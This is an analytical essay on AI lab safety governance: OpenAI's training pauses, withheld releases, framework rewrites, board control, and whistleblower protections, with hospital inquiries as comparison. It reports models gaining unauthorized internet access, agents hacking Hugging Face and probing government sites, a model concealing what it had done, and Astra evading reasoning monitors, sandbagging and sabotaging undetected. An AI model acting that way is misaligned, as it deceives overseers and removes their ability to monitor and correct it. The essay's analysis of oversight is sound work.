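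OpenAI's leaders also supported the pause in public. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to build tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and countries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). He may well be right, but a pause that leaders chose sincerely doesn't show that a safety process could stop reluctant leaders.

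### The second training pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model under test gained limited, unauthorized internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed this to a configuration error that the model had used. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models for training and evaluation, and said it would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. The pause lasted until October 1, according to the company's later account in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

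This was a real and fairly wide stop. As Kahn pointed out, it was also an admission that the improvements OpenAI had announced in August had not been enough. There may have been other failures. The research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's request for comment on this.

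OpenAI announced the training pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the labs to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. President Trump opposed one, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Even so, OpenAI would have found it hard to explain continuing to train that weekend, whatever its internal rules required.

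### The model OpenAI held back

Three days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released at the start of the month. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) describes reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people what it had or had not done.

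Of the publicly described cases, this one looks most like a release gate working as intended. Researchers found a problem, and OpenAI did not release the model. The company also gave up the chance to present it at its annual developer conference the following day, where Altman was due to give the main speech.

The sacrifice was smaller than it might seem, because OpenAI already had a new model on sale, less than four weeks old. A model that hides what it has done is also a poor product as well as a dangerous one, since a business can't safely hand its accounts to an assistant that conceals mistakes. Jain described the decision as a trade-off between keeping the model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it met an obstacle, and an ordinary product manager might have made the same choice.

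There is also no public sign that any executive wanted to release it. Altman had already joined the calls for a slowdown, and industry leaders were due to meet Trump the next day. According to the reports, researchers raised the alarm, but the reports do not cover whether the SAG recommended against release, the SSC intervened, or leadership agreed with its staff. If leadership agreed, the case supports the surgical experiments' finding that people speak up more readily to leaders who want to hear from them, but it is not evidence that the researchers could have won against a chief executive who disagreed.

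### The evaluation that nobody stopped

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a different kind of case, because the important decisions were about whether to keep testing, and no one was asking for permission to release a model.

The first opportunity to stop the tests came in May. A team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand how serious this was. In late May, an internal team also saw models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. It isn't clear whether the people who saw these things told anyone with the authority to halt the tests.

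It is clearer who decided on June 27 to let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff made the decision after a monitoring tool raised an alert. Nothing made public so far suggests that an executive overruled them or told them to carry on, so this was probably not a senior override by the definition used for the other cases.

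It could still reflect earlier choices by senior people. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations. The company had concentrated them on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskier. So the on-call staff judged the alert without one of the best sources of information about what the agents were doing. Like many of Hofling's nurses, they may not have recognised the danger they were supposed to report.

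Someone at OpenAI also had to decide to restart the evaluations on July 7, but the available accounts do not give that person's name or seniority. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly and gone to the police.

The SSC's only known role came after the damage, when OpenAI announced on July 21 that the committee would oversee the investigation.

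An outside investigation could have established who knew about the earlier warnings, but OpenAI set narrow limits on the one it commissioned. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week was a reasonable place to start because it included many of the key events, but the warnings in May and the decision not to stop in June came earlier. The resulting 91-page report focuses on how the agents cooperated, but the managers' decisions needed the same attention.

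### What stays out of the record

Companies have good reason to announce a delay, because it makes them look careful. When a leader overrides reviewers' objections, the leader wants the decision forgotten, and the reviewers usually still work at the company, so they have reason to keep quiet too. The table shows how each case became public.

| Case | Route of override | Main evidence | When the public learned |
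|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Treated as exempt, or review ignored | Former employee, then Microsoft's correction | More than a year later |
| Bard, 2023 | Advice rejected, and allegedly rewritten | Press report, disputed by the director | Within weeks |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Allegedly declared exempt | Sworn testimony | Under oath, more than two years later |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Time cut | Anonymous staff, partly confirmed by OpenAI | About two months later |
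| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Advice rejected | OpenAI's admission | About a week later |
| Two SSC delays | None | Sworn testimony | When Kolter testified |
| First training pause, 2026 | None | OpenAI's announcement | Within weeks |
| Second training pause, 2026 | None | OpenAI's announcement | Five days after the incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None | OpenAI's statement | Before any release |

OpenAI may have learned from its mistakes over the period in the table, since it gave the SSC real powers and had a serious scare in July 2026. But the table would show much the same improvement if nothing had changed, because overrides can take longer than delays to become public. The public learned about the 2026 delays almost at once, whereas the most serious allegation from 2023 came out under oath only because of a lawsuit. Any override from the summer of 2026 could easily still be secret.

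An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose reviewers at a lab object to 40 releases, and leaders override them 30 times and delay the release 10 times. If one in ten overrides and eight in ten delays become public, outsiders will hear of three overrides and eight delays. They will conclude that the lab listens to its reviewers about 73% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

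There is also an opposite bias toward failures, because reporters and opposing lawyers look for scandals and nobody leaks the story of a review that went smoothly. The SSC's two delays became public only because Kolter had to testify, so there may be other successes that were never reported. No one can work out the size of either bias from a handful of cases, so counting the rows in the table would be misleading. The Copenhagen researchers could compare a hospital's records with video of the operations, but nobody outside a lab has a comparable record of what happened inside it.

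The two training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could all have happened even if the safety process had no power. Senior people at OpenAI wanted the pauses and were under pressure to act. A veto is tested only when leaders want a release, reviewers refuse it, and the leaders give way even though they still disagree. None of the publicly described cases clearly meets those conditions.

In the two delays that Kolter described, the committee might have held back models that executives wanted to release sooner. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing, for each model, the launch date its executives wanted, the committee's reason for objecting and the actual release date. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when and how the committee has used its power to delay releases.

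## Can leaders change the rules or the reviewers instead?

A surgeon in the middle of an operation can skip the time-out but can't rewrite the checklist, whereas the chief executive of an AI lab can often rewrite the lab's safety rules. Suppose a finished model lacks a safeguard that the rules require. The chief executive could overrule the reviewers, which would leave a record, or could approve new rules that drop the requirement. The reviewers would then find that the model complies, and anyone who checked the file later would see an ordinary release. Appointing more agreeable reviewers could have the same result.

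Leaders can change the rules or the reviewers for honest reasons. A rule written in 2023 may not suit a model built in 2026, and a safety team may work better under a different manager. But such changes are hard to distinguish from ones made to get a model released.

### What OpenAI took out of its rules in 2025

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) therefore no longer had a duty under the framework to assess whether a model was dangerously persuasive. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its usage policies, its published rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research, and gave safety drills a lower priority.

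OpenAI explained these choices by saying it wanted to track only dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. It thought persuasion did not fit. On nuclear weapons, it noted that the essential knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. OpenAI also made AI self-improvement its own category, so the rewrite didn't only loosen the rules.

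A year later, OpenAI brought a version of persuasion back into its formal rules. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and lists "harmful manipulation" as one of the four risks it covers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The subject probably returned because the European code of practice includes it, and executives can't amend a law the way they can amend their own framework.

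### When a rival releases first

The 2025 rewrite also contains the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release makes the world more dangerous regardless of what OpenAI does, so its own safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released such a model, and it must share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival.

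The clause's conditions do limit OpenAI, and the public announcement is the most useful one. But OpenAI judges whether the overall risk has meaningfully risen, and a series of small changes could add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it relaxes its safeguards ten times and each change raises the risk by 3%, which it considers too little to matter. The risk would end up about 34% higher. Staying more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this if the rival keeps weakening its own safeguards.

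OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause. It applies to fewer models than the Preparedness Framework but covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model OpenAI releases to the public should have to satisfy both documents, so the Governance Framework, which is the legal document, ought to limit how far the company can use the clause about rivals.

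The two documents also have different amendment procedures. Leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the SAG makes a recommendation. Several senior people and the SAG can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Staff present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which doesn't sound like a right to refuse them. The SSC may have more power than that suggests, because OpenAI's memorandum with California in effect gives it the right to approve safety decisions.

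### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities got too far ahead of its safety measures (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

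The argument has some force. If one company pauses, others can still build the same thing, and the company that pauses may lose the money and influence it needs to improve safety elsewhere. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. A commitment to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company, and rivals are the main reason it would.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons. The signatories also objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

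Under the Anthropic safety policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them. That is a higher bar than OpenAI sets for changing its Preparedness Framework, but Anthropic still dropped the promise.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released a leading model in early September. This is some evidence against the claim that a company can't pause alone without falling behind its competitors. But a year-long pause, which the old promise could have required, would set a company back far more.

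### A standard written while the model waited

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It had not yet made that update when it announced that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, on August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to suit future models and the environments they run in. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

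On September 1, without waiting for the new version, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the existing framework, and it released the model two days later. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted to require before training continued.

The old text did not specify a standard for Critical models, so OpenAI did not weaken a written rule to let a model through. Most of what it added while Astra waited was stricter than before. OpenAI isolated its research systems more thoroughly, monitored more of them, and required models to pass an alignment test before internal use.

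Nobody had written the standard beforehand, and one result shows why that matters. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being caught.

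OpenAI reasonably answered that these findings came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved. In one set of tests, Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of cases instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. That improvement may well outweigh the loss. But a standard written a year earlier might have set a minimum rate at which monitors had to catch a model trying to evade them. Astra would then have had to meet that rate, or OpenAI would have had to lower it publicly.

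If a rule is ambiguous, leaders can sometimes loosen it without changing its text. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had reached the High category for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's framework leaves plenty of room for such disputes. It lists safeguards against misalignment as required for large-scale internal use of a High model, but the accompanying description of the danger refers to models that can also work alone for long periods. The requirement could therefore apply to every High model or only to the more independent ones. The framework gives outsiders no say in which reading is right.

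### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

In 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. That October it also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems.

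The next large change came in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She became vice president of research and safety, a new position. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

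News of the merger came out on July 10, while OpenAI's agents were still attacking Hugging Face and apparently before the company knew its models were responsible, so the merger probably wasn't a response to the attack.

At the end of the month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team and called this streamlining before a stock market listing. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own version.

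Both sides say that separate senior people are responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these leaders, and another for AI self-improvement, all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists if different people are responsible for its subjects.

Dividing the work by subject could still cause problems, because some dangers involve more than one subject. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get around the monitoring that the company relies on to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist could miss how serious this is for biology. Jain or the SAG could combine the specialists' findings, but only if each specialist reports the part that looks harmless on its own.

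### Is it better to have safety staff inside research?

People who work beside the researchers learn about a problem earlier and can do more about it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes at several stages, from the mix of data in its initial training to how OpenAI later graded its answers. A reviewer who first sees a finished model can't make any of those changes and can only recommend a delay or an extra filter, when a launch date may already be set.

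Embedded staff may also be more likely to be listened to, because a researcher is more likely to take a warning from a colleague who helped build the model than from a separate department that objects at the end. OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the merger, which is at least consistent with safety staff having influence under the new arrangement.

The drawback is that the same manager is now responsible for research progress and for the findings that could slow it down. Even if Glaese weighs the two fairly, the chief executive and the SSC may never learn of a disagreement that she settles within her own department. This reportedly happened with Google's chatbot Bard, when a director removed her own reviewers' recommendation before the document went to executives. Assessors whose promotions depend on the research organisation also have more reason to phrase a finding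 gently. In the London hospitals, by contrast, infection specialists were willing to correct surgeons partly because they did not belong to the surgical team.

The earlier arrangement was only partly independent. The Preparedness team both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, so it was already judging some of its own work. Its members also worked for the same chief executive as everyone else.

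The case for embedding staff applies mostly to people who build safeguards, because they need to be close to the model. People who judge whether the safeguards are good enough need access to the same information, but they don't need the same boss. A lab that put both groups under the head of research would gain the benefits of embedding the builders but needlessly give up the reviewers' independence.

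Outside assessors could restore some of that independence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors don't need a promotion from Glaese, but they still depend on OpenAI for access, and the company can decide not to repeat the pilot.

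### The board that removed Sam Altman

A board's power to replace a chief executive doesn't always protect its own members from being replaced. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

On November 17 of that year, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him, and other investors pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Five days after his removal, OpenAI announced he would come back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

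Several senior people had shared the directors' doubts. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence. Sutskever, one of the four directors, said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". Yet Sutskever signed the employees' letter, and Murati later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Their doubts about him evidently did not make them willing to see the company fall apart over him.

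The employees may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman, or because they thought the directors had acted unfairly by not explaining themselves. They also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The letter can't show which motive mattered most.

It is also unclear whether this was a dispute about safety. Nolan writes that the removal was attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, particularly on AI safety. But according to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The new board oversaw that review, so it wasn't a disinterested account of the old board.

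The episode does show that the board's legal power was not enough. No court or shareholder vote overturned the decision. The directors gave way because the staff could leave and a large investor was ready to hire them, which would have left the nonprofit controlling little more than an empty company.

Delaying a single model is much less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive. Employees are unlikely to resign because a launch slips by three weeks, and by Zico Kolter's account the SSC's two formal delays met no pushback. The events of 2023 are more relevant to what would happen if a chief executive ignored the committee. The board's last resort would be to dismiss him, and every director knows that the 2023 dismissal was reversed within days. The directors would have a better chance of making a dismissal last if they could immediately tell staff which danger they had acted on and what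 evidence they had.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated October 26, 2026, would protect the company from a shareholder revolt. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reported that public investors would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share.

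The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing voting control. That control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This arrangement helps careful leaders resist investors who push for a hasty release. It doesn't restrain hasty leaders, because the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only the trust can restrain them, and only indirectly, by choosing directors who could then replace Amodei. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive directly in 2023. Anthropic's employees and customers could still leave, whatever the share structure.

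The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so whether the trust is a real check on the founders depends on who has to agree to an amendment. If the founders' 50.1% were enough, they could remove the trust's power to elect directors when they most disliked its choices, whereas a requirement for the trustees' consent would mean persuading the people who are supposed to check them.

### Three questions to ask about any framework

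The same reasoning suggests three questions about a lab's safety rules: who may amend them, with what notice, and whether an amendment can apply to a model already under review. The table applies these questions to OpenAI's two documents.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may amend it? | Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG | OpenAI, through a process run by its legal department; the SSC and the Irish board see material changes |
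| With what notice? | None promised | None beforehand; a public changelog within 30 days after a material change |
| Can a change apply to a model under review? | Yes, nothing prevents it | Yes, nothing prevents it |

The answer to the first question should include someone the chief executive can't dismiss. The SAG doesn't meet that condition, because leadership appoints its members. The SSC comes closer, especially if its approval right covers amendments.

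Notice is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to object. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. The company has 30 days to publish a changelog when it amends the Frontier Governance Framework, so it could have amended the framework during that review and explained the change after the model was on sale. However, OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority.

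The answer to the third question depends on whether the change strengthens or weakens the rules. A lab that discovers a new danger should be able to add a safeguard at once, even for a model that is nearly ready. A weaker rule can usually wait for the next model, and if it can't, the lab should have to explain why. Neither of OpenAI's documents makes this distinction.

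## Does whistleblowing work when internal objections fail?

An employee who still thinks a model is dangerous after the lab's leaders reject the objection can drop the matter or take it to someone outside the chain of command. Hospital staff in England have faced the same choice, and three public inquiries recorded what happened after they raised the alarm.

### Warnings that reached the top

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988 and came to believe that too many children were dying after heart surgery there. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, and he later collected his own figures on the deaths. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons involved, became the hospital's medical director, so a complaint about the surgery could end up with him. At a meeting of clinicians in January 1995, Bolsin opposed an operation planned for the next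 day on an 18-month-old boy, Joshua Loveday. His colleagues went ahead with the operation, and the boy died.

Ian Kennedy's public inquiry estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. It described a "club culture" that left too much power with a few people. By then the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, had struck Roylance and Wisheart off its register, and Bolsin had moved to Australia.

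Helene Donnelly, a nurse at Stafford Hospital, reported that emergency staff were falsifying waiting times to meet a government target. She filed nearly 100 incident reports, and colleagues threatened her. Robert Francis led the inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, the public body that ran the hospital. He concluded in 2013 that its board had not listened enough to patients or staff.

In September 2026 Lady Justice Thirlwall published her report on how the Countess of Chester Hospital responded when doctors suspected that a colleague was deliberately harming babies. A jury had convicted that colleague, the nurse Lucy Letby, of murdering seven babies. Letby maintains her innocence, and the inquiry did not review the convictions. Thirlwall found "a complete failure" to protect the babies despite the doctors' repeated concerns (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect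 babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). She said that nurses, doctors and managers all made errors (ABC News, 2026, *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies*).

But the executives had more power to act than anyone else. Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the inquiry criticised the chief executive, medical director and nursing director for obstructing a police investigation. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) repeats the inquiry's finding of "an exercise in spin" to avoid calling the police.

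The board could have overruled the executives, but at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016 it accepted their plan, even though the consultants had told the hospital of their suspicions. One non-executive director disagreed and took his concerns directly to the nursing director, one of the executives whose plan he was questioning. He also kept the chair informed, but the chair and the other directors thought the plan was sufficient. They did not change their minds about involving the police until May 2017.

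Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, thinks the inquiry should have criticised this board, as the Bristol and Mid Staffordshire inquiries criticised the boards they examined. He also explains that such boards struggle because non-executives typically work three or four days a month, often have no clinical training, and depend on the executives for information.

In their closing submissions to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), the senior managers accepted that their relationship with the consultants had broken down. The medical director called it one of the greatest regrets of his career. The managers had faced a hard decision because the cause of the deaths was uncertain and the doctors could not prove their suspicion. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* do not require such proof. They call for a one-page protocol under which managers must act at once on any good-faith suspicion that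 a health worker has deliberately harmed a patient, whether or not they believe it. Managers may drop a concern only if it is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgment.

Outside bodies did little better than the board. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the inquiry found that the hospital regulator failed to ask the right questions. It also found that the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health should have known from the start that this was a matter for the police.

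### Silent staff or deaf organisations?

Aled Jones and Daniel Kelly, two health researchers at Cardiff University, argued in *Deafening silence?* (2014) that commentators on health care scandals often ask why staff kept silent when staff had in fact raised the problem, sometimes many times and informally. Jones and Kelly call organisations that fail to respond to such warnings "deaf". A hospital can address staff silence with training, a hotline or legal protection, but if its leaders have already ignored several warnings, a hotline only gives them another.

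In Bristol, Stafford and Chester, the main problem was that the hospitals ignored warnings. That doesn't show that ignored warnings are a more common problem than silence, because an inquiry can find a warning only if somebody gave one, and a hospital that acts on a warning rarely faces an inquiry. Ignoring staff can also silence them, as in Lusaka, where junior staff stopped suggesting the surgical checklist after senior colleagues brushed them off.

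The Countess of Chester had a policy for raising concerns, which the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* covers in a chapter titled "Speak Out Safely". One witness told the inquiry that Britain's whistleblowing law was broadly adequate for health staff, but that staff lacked assurance that someone would act on their concerns and that colleagues would not shun them.

A focus on finance may help explain why managers don't listen to objections. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* notes that the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasised finance, and that its non-executives included accountants and businesspeople. An AI lab's directors are also likely to know more about the cost of a delayed launch than about the test result that caused the delay.

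### England's speak-up guardians

After Mid Staffordshire, the government asked Francis to review how the health service treated staff who raised concerns. His 2015 report led every NHS trust to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up guardian. A guardian listens to staff who can't or won't go through their manager, passes the concern to someone who can deal with it, and tells the staff member what happened. Guardians don't investigate cases and can't order anyone to act.

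The trust employs its guardian, who normally reports to the chief executive but can also go to the board, where one non-executive director is responsible for speaking up. This arrangement is useful when the problem is a ward manager or a surgeon. At Chester, a guardian who went past the executives to the board would have found that the board agreed with the executives.

Staff in England brought more than 32,000 cases to guardians in 2023–24. Only about one in five involved patient safety or the quality of care, and many more concerned how colleagues treated one another. In about 4% of cases, staff said they had suffered for speaking up. That figure probably understates retaliation, because punishment can come long after a guardian records the case.

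Jones led the main national evaluation of the guardian scheme, published in 2022. His team interviewed guardians across England and studied six trusts closely. The job varied greatly between trusts, and many guardians had too little protected time for it. Some did it on top of another post. The evaluation could describe how the scheme worked, but it could not establish whether guardians make patients safer because it had no comparable trusts without them.

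The annual NHS staff survey suggests that guardians have not stopped organisations from ignoring concerns. In 2024 about 62% of staff said they felt safe raising anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address it. Both figures had barely moved in three years. Many staff therefore seem to feel safe raising concerns but doubt that their organisation will act on them.

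A National Guardian's Office trained the guardians, issued guidance and reviewed how trusts handled cases, but it could not compel a trust to change. In her July 2025 review of England's patient safety bodies, Penny Dash recommended closing the office and moving its work into the bodies that run the health service. The government agreed, though individual trusts were to keep their guardians. The office had never been fully independent, because health service bodies funded it, but its closure would deprive a guardian in dispute with a chief executive of support from outside the trust.

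### What OpenAI made departing staff sign

Some AI companies made it expensive for former employees to speak out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Staff who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. The test became public because he was willing to lose that money, and most people with something to disclose probably would not be.

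Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to earned equity, although Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. Within days, press coverage led the company to remove the clause from its standard papers and release most former employees from it.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the authorities might pay them. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible securities law violations. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.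 The SEC normally keeps an inquiry confidential unless it brings a case, so whistleblowers may never learn whether it investigated their complaints.

### The policies labs have published

In October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which gives staff a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and says the company won't retaliate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in summer 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

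Anthropic's safety policy at that time let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. The route to the board was sensible because the officer helped decide on releases. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

These policies depend on who handles the reports. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies it assessed 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. A company may have both without mentioning them in its framework. But if it has neither, a report about the chief executive's decision is likely to go to someone who answers to the chief executive.

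### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

In October 2026, three employees whom OpenAI had fired said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputed this and said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Both accounts could be partly true. Evidence that a model is dangerous is usually confidential, so an employee with a legitimate warning may break a legitimate rule by showing that evidence to the wrong person.

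OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security. The company later fired him and accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the memo was a major reason he was fired, and OpenAI denied this. An outsider can't settle such a dispute without knowing how the company treats people who mishandle information but have never criticised it.

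A former engineer at xAI sued the company in June 2026, saying it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Mullick (2026) reported in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that his concerns involved the company's chatbot Grok and wider risks from AI. The claims in a lawsuit are only one side's account until a court has tested them. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did.

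Other staff resign before speaking out. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. A resignation attracts attention and removes the threat of dismissal, but the lab loses someone who was willing to object. The researcher also loses access to the evidence and can't check whether anything has changed.

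None of these cases shows a protected channel stopping or changing a release, but a channel that did so quietly would probably not have made the news.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify, but a salesperson who sees an alarming email probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation.

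SB 53 covers disclosures by employees who have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but journalists are not on the list.

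An employee who sues must first show that their disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals, the company would have to produce strong evidence that it would have fired the same people for mishandling information even if they had never mentioned safety. But this rule applies only if the employee's job, their concern and the person they told all fall within the act.

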